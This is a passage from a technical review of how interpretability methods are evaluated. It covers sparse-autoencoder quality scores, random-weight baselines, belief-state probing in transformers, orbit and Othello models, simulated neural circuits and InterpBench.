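Sparse probing performed best, and it had little or no positive correlation with MCC on the features that the SAEs were not expected to represent. But Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is a lenient test. In these SAEs, MCC rose slightly or stayed level as L0 increased, while F1 fell steadily in four of the five designs. A score that measured only L0 could therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. The results for single features with 16 units show this pattern, as do those for TPP with 500. For combinations, both correlations are clearly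 positive, so those results are better evidence that probing measures quality.

The score also stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 units, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

#### TPP and SCR

At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with MCC on features the SAEs should represent, but correlated at +0.42 on features they should not represent. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a valid score. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing of the two groups of features.

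At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric looks acceptable when the oracle is left out. A simple calculation suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the target attribute and the spurious one both have strength 1, and the biased classifier gives them equal weight. Their total is 2 when both are present and 0 when neither is, so the classifier predicts yes when the total is above 1. On balanced test data, samples with only one attribute fall at this threshold, and the classifier gets about half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

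Now switch off the spurious attribute completely. Every sample with the target has a total of 1, so the classifier gets half of those right and all of the others, which is again 75%. An SAE that removed only half of the spurious attribute would do better:

| Attributes present | Total before | After complete removal | After half removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Target only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
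| Spurious only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

In this example, complete removal gives an SCR of 0 and half removal gives 0.5. Real classifiers will weight the attributes less evenly, but the flaw doesn't depend on the weights being exactly equal. It arises because the classifier's threshold is set for when both attributes are present, and nobody adjusts it after removing one.

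Chanin also repeated the test on variants of the generator. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features were active more often. He considers this difference too large to be sampling noise. However, each variant had only five trained SAEs, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking is enough to lower a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. This makes the difference weaker evidence than the result for the oracle.

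### Differences too small to measure

A valid score is of little use if it is too noisy to separate the models under comparison. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, then two SAEs evaluated once each need to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is significant at the 5% level. (The factor is √2, because both scores are noisy, times 2.78, the appropriate value when s comes from only five runs.)

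For sparse probing with one unit, the standard deviation was 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs is 0.035. In the sae-probes version, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, the smallest reliable difference is 0.004. At the standard setting, TPP had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so two SAEs would need to differ by 0.039, which is more than the mean score.

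These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation. Training adds more noise, as it did for the image models. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores distinguished the versions better than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL, a test of editing. On several others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

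The scores also ranked the SAEs differently. Among four SAEs chosen to be very different, the average rank correlation between scores was +0.44, but among the four Matryoshka versions it was +0.08. Researchers who propose a new design usually compare it with a similar one, and in such comparisons the choice of score can decide the result.

Reconstruction error was by far the most stable score in the audit, but it can rank the true dictionary below a wrong one.

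Chanin also tracked the scores during training on Gemma-2-2B, and treats a decline as a sign of a bad score. Both TPP and SCR declined with 500 units switched off. This criterion assumes that training improves an SAE, but training can move an SAE that starts from the true features away from them. The synthetic data support his verdict on SCR, which has a strongly negative correlation with MCC at that setting, but not on TPP, which has a correlation of +0.60.

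### Baselines with random parts

On real activations there is no oracle, but it is easy to build a model that should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they had fixed some components at random values:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
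- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when each unit fires are random, and only the thresholds and the dictionary are trained.

Korznikov and colleagues report that fully trained SAEs do not score much better than these baselines, although they should if the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features. The trained SAEs reached 0.90 on automated interpretability against 0.87 for the baselines, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing with one unit, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing.

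For the interpretability score, one language model describes a unit from the texts that activate it most, and a second uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, tries to change one fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, by replacing some of the unit activations with those for another city. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

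No single baseline achieved all of these results. For one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

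The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. Across three layers and two designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one unit, and 20 of 30 on editing. So "match" is too strong, although several of the gaps are small.

#### What the baselines can still learn

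The decoder baselines are only partly random, because in both of them training can still set the encoder freely. A unit can therefore learn to fire on a real concept even if its direction in the dictionary is arbitrary. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when units fire. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the dictionary of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, as he had done with a synthetic one. Probing accuracy with five units went from 0.858 to 0.857 and interpretability stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

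The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about directions. A unit that starts at a random direction u can move to 0.8u + 0.6f, where f is any feature perpendicular to u, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to f. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a feature lies within any unit's permitted range. That rules out exact matches, but a unit can still learn a substantial part of a feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

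Editing scores on the other layers also need careful interpretation. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because the targeted fact would never change and the other facts would always stay the same. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the frozen baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are close because neither the trained SAE nor the baselines do much better than making no edit.

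A random encoder is the fairest baseline for the scores that depend on firing. In the table, fully trained SAEs score 0.849 on five-unit probing and the random encoder scores 0.731. Chanin found nearly the same gap when he gave an SAE random weights and tuned its threshold to match the original L0: the original scored 0.858 and the random version 0.744. The gap is far larger than the noise, so the score responds to learning. But chance for an SAE with tens of thousands of units is about 0.74 rather than 0.5, because some units will correlate with almost any concept by accident. An accuracy of 0.74 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has learned anything, which would be easy to miss without the random encoder for comparison.

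Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluation rather than of SAEs.

### Similarity among the learned directions

An SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to detect this from the dictionary alone. Take two units that should represent the perpendicular features f₁ and f₂, but both contain some of a third, so that they point along f₁ + 0.3f₃ and f₂ + 0.3f₃. Their cosine similarity is 0.09/1.09 = 0.08 instead of 0. The proposed score averages this over all pairs of the h units:

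decoder similarity = (2 / (h(h − 1))) × the sum over pairs i < j of |dᵢ · dⱼ|

Decoder similarity uses the absolute value because units can share a feature with opposite signs. On the synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features and a true L0 of 11, decoder similarity, averaged over five seeds, was lowest at the true L0. The same was true of JumpReLU SAEs.

The method needs no labels, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried it on language models. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 units at many values of L0. For Llama-3.2-1B, the curve had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, similarity rose sharply at low L0, but the rest of the curve was almost flat, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, which was also where sparse probing worked best. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum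 was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure.

There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, most units overlapped less with typical inputs than at 200, but a second group overlapped strongly with typical inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the L0 was too high for some units and too low for others. They recommend the score mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, especially for models of biological or chemical data, where labelled concepts for probing may not exist.

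Decoder similarity can't be used to compare different kinds of dictionary. Random directions in D dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.017 for Gemma-2-2B. A frozen decoder that has learned nothing would therefore score extremely well. The score also fails on the colour-and-shape data, where the true dictionary and the wrong one that SAEs learned score the same.

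The argument for the score also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If related concepts have overlapping directions in a language model, as they did in the small networks trained on word co-occurrence, the correct dictionary would not have the lowest similarity. The score's agreement with sparse probing doesn't show that it picks the correct dictionary, because both scores are label-free.

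### Agreement between training runs

Another option is to train the same design twice with different random seeds and compare the results. If the two runs give different accounts of the same activations, at most one can be the single correct account. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the truth, and note that researchers can measure it on any data.

Published results on SAE consistency seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025, according to Chanin, that runs of the same SAE with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Song and colleagues argued the same year that consistency should be a standard measure of SAE quality. Nelson and colleagues report that Song's group also found the dictionaries of TopK SAEs to be stable. The score Song's group used is an MCC that compares a run's features with those of a second run instead of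 the true features.

Different criteria may explain part of the conflict. Ghosh and colleagues applied several criteria to their BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. They matched units once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. For 67% of the units, both matchings gave the same partner, and the average similarity of matched directions was 0.45. The 2% figure given earlier counts only units that also had a similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and dictionary. Depending on the criterion, these SAEs could be called moderately similar or almost entirely different.

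Even when units share a partner, this is weak evidence that they have the same meaning. In one poorly aligned pair, the unit from the smaller run responded to the word "average", while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

This comparison may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched units have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of units, this would be very unlikely for independent runs, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, directions are still close to their starting points even once explained variance has almost levelled off. Two runs with the same starting weights can therefore agree because neither has moved far, so a test of agreement needs runs with different starting weights.

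#### Why agreement is necessary

Suppose two units from different runs are meant to represent the same feature, and their cosine similarity is a. The angle between them is at most the sum of their angles to the true feature, so at least one of them must be off by half the angle between them or more. Its similarity to the true feature is then at most

√((1 + a)/2)

If two units have a similarity of a = 0.45 to each other, they can't both have a similarity above 0.85 to the same true feature, so at least one would fail a cut-off of 0.9. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, each has a similarity of about √a, or 0.67, to the true feature. Low agreement between the units therefore limits recovery, whatever the true features are.

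When an SAE has fewer units than there are features, two runs might find different features that are all correct. If each run recovered a random 4,096 of the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench-16k, the two runs would share only about a quarter of the features they found. In practice, training favours common features, so the overlap is larger, but some disagreement about rare features would still be harmless.

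Training runs with different seeds can also differ only in their choice of axes. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that features that change from seed to seed carry little information for reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. The factors of Thurstone's boxes before rotation were similar, because the data fixed the space they spanned but not their directions within it.

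#### Why agreement is not sufficient

Two runs will also agree if they make the same mistake. In the one-unit example of feature hedging, every successful run ends at the same tilted direction. If the parent usually occurs with its child, the runs can have an agreement of 1 with each other but a similarity of only 0.76 to the parent. Absorption is just as reproducible, because the sparsity penalty favours it in every run.

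Some methods would pass the test on any data. Principal component analysis, for instance, has no random seed, so it gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement for several designs on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160m. The second design below, AbsTopK, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so its units can also be active with a negative sign. The third adds a penalty on overlap between units that are active together and an encoder that works in five steps. "Shared units" is the approximate number of active units, out of 40, that two runs have in common for the same input, calculated from the overlap they report:

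| Design | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: shared units | Pythia: error | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: shared units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 8 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 31 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 40 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 22 |

TopK did poorly on the synthetic data partly because the generator can give features negative true strengths, and a single TopK unit cannot represent both signs of a feature. Covering both signs of all 4,096 features would take 8,192 units. TopK had 4,096, so different runs may have covered different halves.

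The AbsTopK results show why researchers should compare codes as well as dictionaries. The two runs learned very similar directions on the synthetic data but shared only 26 of 40 active units. When Nelson and colleagues found the codes for the same dictionaries with a separate search, the runs shared about 38, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder.

On the synthetic data, lower error went with higher agreement, but on Pythia-160m this relationship was reversed. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the lowest agreement there, and AbsTopK had the highest of both. A researcher would choose a different design depending on which score they trusted. Sparse probing did not help with the choice, since all the designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

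Chanin's audit does not cover agreement between runs or decoder similarity. Researchers could easily compute both for SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench-16k and correlate them with MCC, as he did for the other scores. The benchmark would be a hard test for agreement in particular, because separate runs are most likely to learn the same wrong features when there are hierarchies and too few units, as there are in this benchmark.

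## Tests on trained networks whose data or circuits are known

In the tests described so far, researchers built the SAE's input vectors themselves, so the vectors were certain to contain the true features. A language model's activations come from a trained network, and knowing exactly how the training data was generated does not guarantee that the network uses the same variables, because other variables may predict the data equally well. Several groups have studied this problem with networks trained on data from a known process or trained to contain a known circuit.

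### Beliefs about a hidden state

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a proxy objective if the real aim is a network that represents the process behind the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this proxy in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens.

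One of their examples has three states. S₀ always emits 0, S₁ then emits 1, S_R then emits a random bit, and the cycle repeats. An observer who knows these rules can assign a probability to each state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief, η. After each token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who starts with equal probabilities would reach these beliefs:

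| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but not for the one after it. This second token is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 1, 0. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, would have to distinguish the two cases to predict later tokens well. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it is less obvious that it needs to.

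Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 64 dimensions, on two harder processes. They calculated the exact belief b for every possible input, recorded each network's activations a, and used linear regression to find the W and c that bring Wa + c closest to b. Like R² in earlier tests, this measure of recovery is unaffected by linear mixing.

In the first process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression reproduced the fractal. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, it placed every input at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the pattern from unrelated activations. The regression's error also fell during training as the network's predictions improved.

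The second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information not needed to predict the next token. No single layer contained all of this information, and the regression worked only on the activations of all layers together.

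The beliefs in these tests are exact, but the hidden states are not unique, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues argue that the smallest such model is the right reference, because its beliefs correspond to distributions over all future tokens. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make predictions. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites evidence of the same geometry in recurrent networks.

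### What an untrained network already contains

A regression can find information in a network that training did not put there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a process with four states and six tokens, in three versions that differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. He measured the error in the recovered beliefs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In the easy version, the error was 0.029 for the trained networks and 0.032 for networks with random weights. In the medium version, it was 0.025 for both. A regression on the last four tokens had a lower error than either kind of network in all three versions.

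The hidden state in these data changes quickly, so the last few tokens contain nearly all the evidence about it, and even a network with random weights preserves that evidence. In Mess3, the state stays the same 90% of the time, so older tokens matter more. The result therefore doesn't refute Shai and colleagues, whose networks did improve with training, but it shows that such tests need an untrained network for comparison.

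X also tried to recover the rules of the process. He sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the states, and counted how often each cluster followed each other one. The table shows the divergence of these counts from the true transition probabilities:

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | SAE codes of trained network | Shuffled states |
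|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.258 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.416 | 0.367 |

Training clearly helped only in the medium version, and clustering SAE codes instead of raw activations did not help in any version. The results lack a comparison with an oracle, an observer with the exact beliefs. Even an oracle would name the correct state only 56% of the time in the easy version, so clustering its beliefs would not reproduce the transition probabilities exactly either.

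We can conclude little about transformers from the failure in the hard version, because a network could meet the stopping rule without learning anything about the hidden states. Training stopped once a network's loss, measured in nats, was within 0.02 per token of the best possible value. From the published probabilities, we can calculate that an observer who knew the hidden state exactly would gain only about 0.019 nats over one who ignored the context and always predicted the overall token frequencies.

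To test whether the networks use the information, X replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen state and compared the output with the true token probabilities for that state. In the easy version, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323. With the average for a wrong state, it rose to 0.938. The output therefore depends on the part of the activation that distinguishes the states, which regression alone could not establish.

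### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were more critical of prediction as a proxy. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

Their test uses fine-tuning, which means further training on a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines how they will move. A network that relies on this state should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on it. One such quantity is the gravitational force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

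F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance.

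Their oracle received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar states among the training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the examples were enough for a method given the true state. However, the oracle also received the masses, which the network would have had to infer from the motion.

The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning did not give the network an accurate rule for the force, but weak evidence about what the network learned instead. Symbolic regression on inaccurate predictions would probably return a different formula for each sample anyway, so the five formulas do not show that the network contains five laws.

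### Kepler's ellipses as an alternative

Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses both describe these orbits correctly. A planet circling a much heavier star follows an ellipse, and all its later positions can be calculated from the ellipse's shape, the star's mass and the planet's current place on the ellipse, without computing forces. According to the paper's appendix, the simulator produced each orbit this way, by solving Kepler's equation.

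The format of the data also makes the force hard to use. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) wide. Half of the sequences record positions weekly. At 1 AU from a star like the sun, gravity changes a planet's movement from one week to the next by about 0.0145 AU, or about one bin. At 21 AU, the average size of the simulated orbits, the change is about 1/430 of a bin. A network cannot measure so small a force from the last few positions and has to use a longer stretch of the orbit.

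Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also blame the bins and the long context. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the learned vectors for the bins predicted the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86, so the network had not fully learned which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to the earlier positions to prevent errors from building up, and varied how many positions the network received. They then used linear regression to look for both descriptions in the activations:

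| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so a researcher who chose by prediction error would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's.

The short context probably worked because every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass. The masses vary in Vafa and colleagues' data, and two positions reveal a planet's location and velocity but not its star's mass, so the same remedy would need at least a third position. Liu and colleagues also tested only whether regression can find the force, not whether fine-tuning would use it.

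### Why the verdicts differ

Shai and colleagues tested whether information is present in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on such information when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network can contain the information without relying on it in this way. The studies also examined different kinds of variable, since the beliefs summarise everything in the past that matters for future tokens, whereas the force is only one of several quantities from which a network could calculate an orbit.

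Both issues arise in the board game Othello, where players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. To test whether it relies on the board, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They computed two scores, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

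- *Respecting state* is high if different move sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction.
- *Distinguishing state* is high if sequences that lead to different boards tend to get different predictions.

The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the network rely more on the board. But it helped a lot with simpler functions of the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the other.

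Random labels may be too strict a test. A network that represented each square separately could easily learn to count discs, but a random label for a whole board is not a simple function of its squares. The low scores therefore don't show that the network has no representation of the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks partly group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. A network fine-tuned to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal next move, but boards in the same group can allow different moves later.

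### Simulated neural circuits

Neuroscientists use reconstruction as a proxy when they study recordings of spikes, the electrical pulses of neurons. They fit a model that produces the recorded activity from a few hidden variables, and hope that its rules for how those variables change, called its dynamics, match those of the brain circuit. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, provide simulated circuits to test this. (An earlier version had the title *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.)

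1. They train a network on a task. In one, three input channels carry occasional positive or negative pulses, and the network must remember the sign of the last pulse on each.
2. They treat the activity of the network's hidden units as firing rates and draw random spikes from them.
3. They fit a second model to the spikes.
4. They compare the second model's firing rates, hidden variables and dynamics with those of the first network.

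Rate R² measures how well the fitted model reproduces the true firing rates. State R² measures how well a linear function of the true hidden variables predicts the fitted ones, so it falls if the fitted model invents a variable but not if it misses one. A model that tracked only one of the three remembered signs could have a State R² of 1, although its Rate R² would be low.

A fitted model can reconstruct activity better while its hidden variables match the true ones less well. One simulated circuit remembers a stimulus by the timing of an oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues gave the model fitted to it more hidden variables, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fall was small, but the fitted variables wrongly made the circuit appear to store the memory in its average firing rate.

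The 35 models fitted to the three-sign task had between 2 and 64 hidden variables. The smallest reconstructed the activity poorly, and the largest had invented variables. Two label-free scores closely tracked the true ones. Accuracy in predicting the spikes of neurons left out of a model's input tracked Rate R². Cycle-consistency, which measures how well a linear function of a model's predicted firing rates can restore its hidden variables, tracked State R². An invented variable usually increases the reconstruction error unless it barely affects the predicted rates, in which case the rates cannot restore it.

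These results are more encouraging than those for label-free SAE scores. But the 35 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so the scores may be less accurate at ranking models with different designs.

Both scores can miss a more serious error when the circuit's inputs are unknown. Suppose a brief pulse sets a circuit's stored value z to 1, and the rule zₜ₊₁ = zₜ keeps it there. A fitted model with no memory, using the rule zₜ₊₁ = uₜ, could produce identical activity if it inferred an input u that stays at 1 for as long as z does. The model would then attribute the memory to the input instead of the circuit.

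Versteeg and colleagues found this error in practice. Some fitted models scored well on both label-free measures and nearly recovered the true hidden variables, but inferred the wrong inputs. In the example they examined, the dynamics lacked the stable points that hold the memory in the true circuit. Strengthening the penalty on the inferred inputs helped until the model began to fit the data poorly. No label-free score exists for the accuracy of the inputs, and Versteeg and colleagues expect that researchers will need experiments that disturb the circuit or record from several brain areas.

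The first network's activity and dynamics are known exactly. Two assumptions are that brain circuits resemble such networks and that the logarithm of each neuron's firing rate is a linear function of the hidden variables. Most of the scores rely on the second assumption, which the simulated data satisfy by construction.

### Sparse autoencoders on board-game models

For SAEs, board games offer a middle ground between invented vectors and language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two networks that other researchers had trained on lists of moves, one on 20 million random games of Othello and one on 16 million human games of chess. The rules determine the board after every move, so a program can label each activation with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64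 squares give 768 such facts. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- *Coverage* finds the unit that best detects each fact, measured by F1, and averages these F1 values over all facts.
- *Board reconstruction* first finds the units that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a given fact. It then predicts that fact whenever any of its units is active, and computes the F1 of the whole predicted board.

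The two scores differ when a feature is split across units. Suppose two units each detect a different half of the positions with a knight on f3, and neither fires on any other position. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so this fact contributes 0.67 to coverage. Together they detect every such position, so the fact is fully recovered under board reconstruction.

Coverage, like any F1 score, has a high chance level for common facts, so it is easier to interpret next to the score of an SAE with random weights.

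Karvonen and colleagues found units that detect single pieces with high precision, and others that detect a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. They also used the scores to evaluate p-annealing, which replaces the usual sparsity penalty with the sum of the code entries, each raised to a power p. During training, p falls from 1 to 0.2, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active units. SAEs trained with p-annealing outperformed ordinary SAEs and matched a design that needs more compute, on both the older label-free scores and the new ones.

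The board state is known in these tests, but Karvonen and colleagues infer that the networks represent it from the networks' legal moves and from earlier work with probes. If a network represented only part of the board, even a perfect SAE would score below 1. The score also depends on which facts the SAE is tested against. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work on Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether the labels recorded each disc's colour or whether it belonged to the player about to move. A unit that detects "my disc on d4" fires for black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns. As a detector of black discs, it would be right only about half the time, although it represents the board correctly.

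### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) removes some of this uncertainty by controlling what the network computes. It starts from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformers. The circuits of these transformers are known exactly, but most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap, so Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the same circuits with more realistic weights.

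The method swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a program computes v = 3x and then returns v + 2, and researchers want one component of the network to hold v. For x = 1, the output should be 5. If they replace that component's activation with its activation for x = 4, the output should be 12 + 2 = 14. Training penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the program's output after the same swap.

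This earlier method never swaps components outside the intended circuit, so those components can still affect the output. For example, two of them might add x and −x, which cancel out in normal use. The stricter version by Gupta and colleagues also swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. They trained their main models until all swaps on the validation data gave the correct result.

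The collection has 86 transformers, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, was clearly better than a method that selects whole components by training a mask (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on ordinary networks had left it unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a faster, approximate method, did poorly in its basic form, but a version with more accurate gradients was close to ACDC.

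Direct intervention establishes the role of each component, but only for inputs like those in training. The swaps replace a component's entire activation, so they do not determine the direction in which it stores a variable. Researchers could therefore check whether an SAE's units fire at the right times, but would not have a list of true directions for computing the mean correlation coefficient. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for superposition.

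### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

For an ordinary language model, researchers can approximate an oracle by building a dictionary from labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. The dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute, so it represents an activation as a sum of three directions:

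x ≈ (next name is Mary) + (repeated name is John) + (Mary comes first)

This sum approximates the activations well throughout the circuit that earlier researchers identified for the task. Replacing one direction with another, such as the one for "next name is Anna", changes the corresponding attribute precisely. The dictionary shows that a sparse and usable description exists, and SAEs trained without labels can be compared with it.

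The researchers chose the attributes in this dictionary, whereas the oracle for SynthSAEBench-16k was the source of its data. Other attributes could work as well. For example, a dictionary could combine the next name with the order, with one direction for "Mary is next and comes first" and another for "Mary is next and comes second". It would reconstruct the activations at least as well with two active directions instead of three, though it would need about twice as many directions for the next name. An SAE with enough units might learn such combinations, as with the colours and shapes earlier, and would then score badly against the supervised dictionary even though it had not misrepresented the network.

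## What a synthetic result shows about real data

Factor analysts asked in the 1960s how far simulated results carry over to real data. Tucker and colleagues could cite three datasets with a known structure: Thurstone's boxes, and two by the psychologist R. B. Cattell and co-workers, about balls and cups of coffee. Each was a single case in which factor analysis had worked. To find out when it stops working, Tucker and colleagues wanted data with a known structure in which they could vary both the distance from the factor model and the quality of the simulated experiment.

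### Minor factors

The factor model splits the variance of a test score between common factors and a unique part that affects only that score. Tucker and colleagues thought that real scores also depend on many small influences outside the researcher's area of interest. They therefore added 180 minor factors with random loadings, which shrink by 2% from one minor factor to the next. The variance of test j then has three shares, for the major factors, the minor factors and the unique part:

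b₁ⱼ² + b₂ⱼ² + b₃ⱼ² = 1

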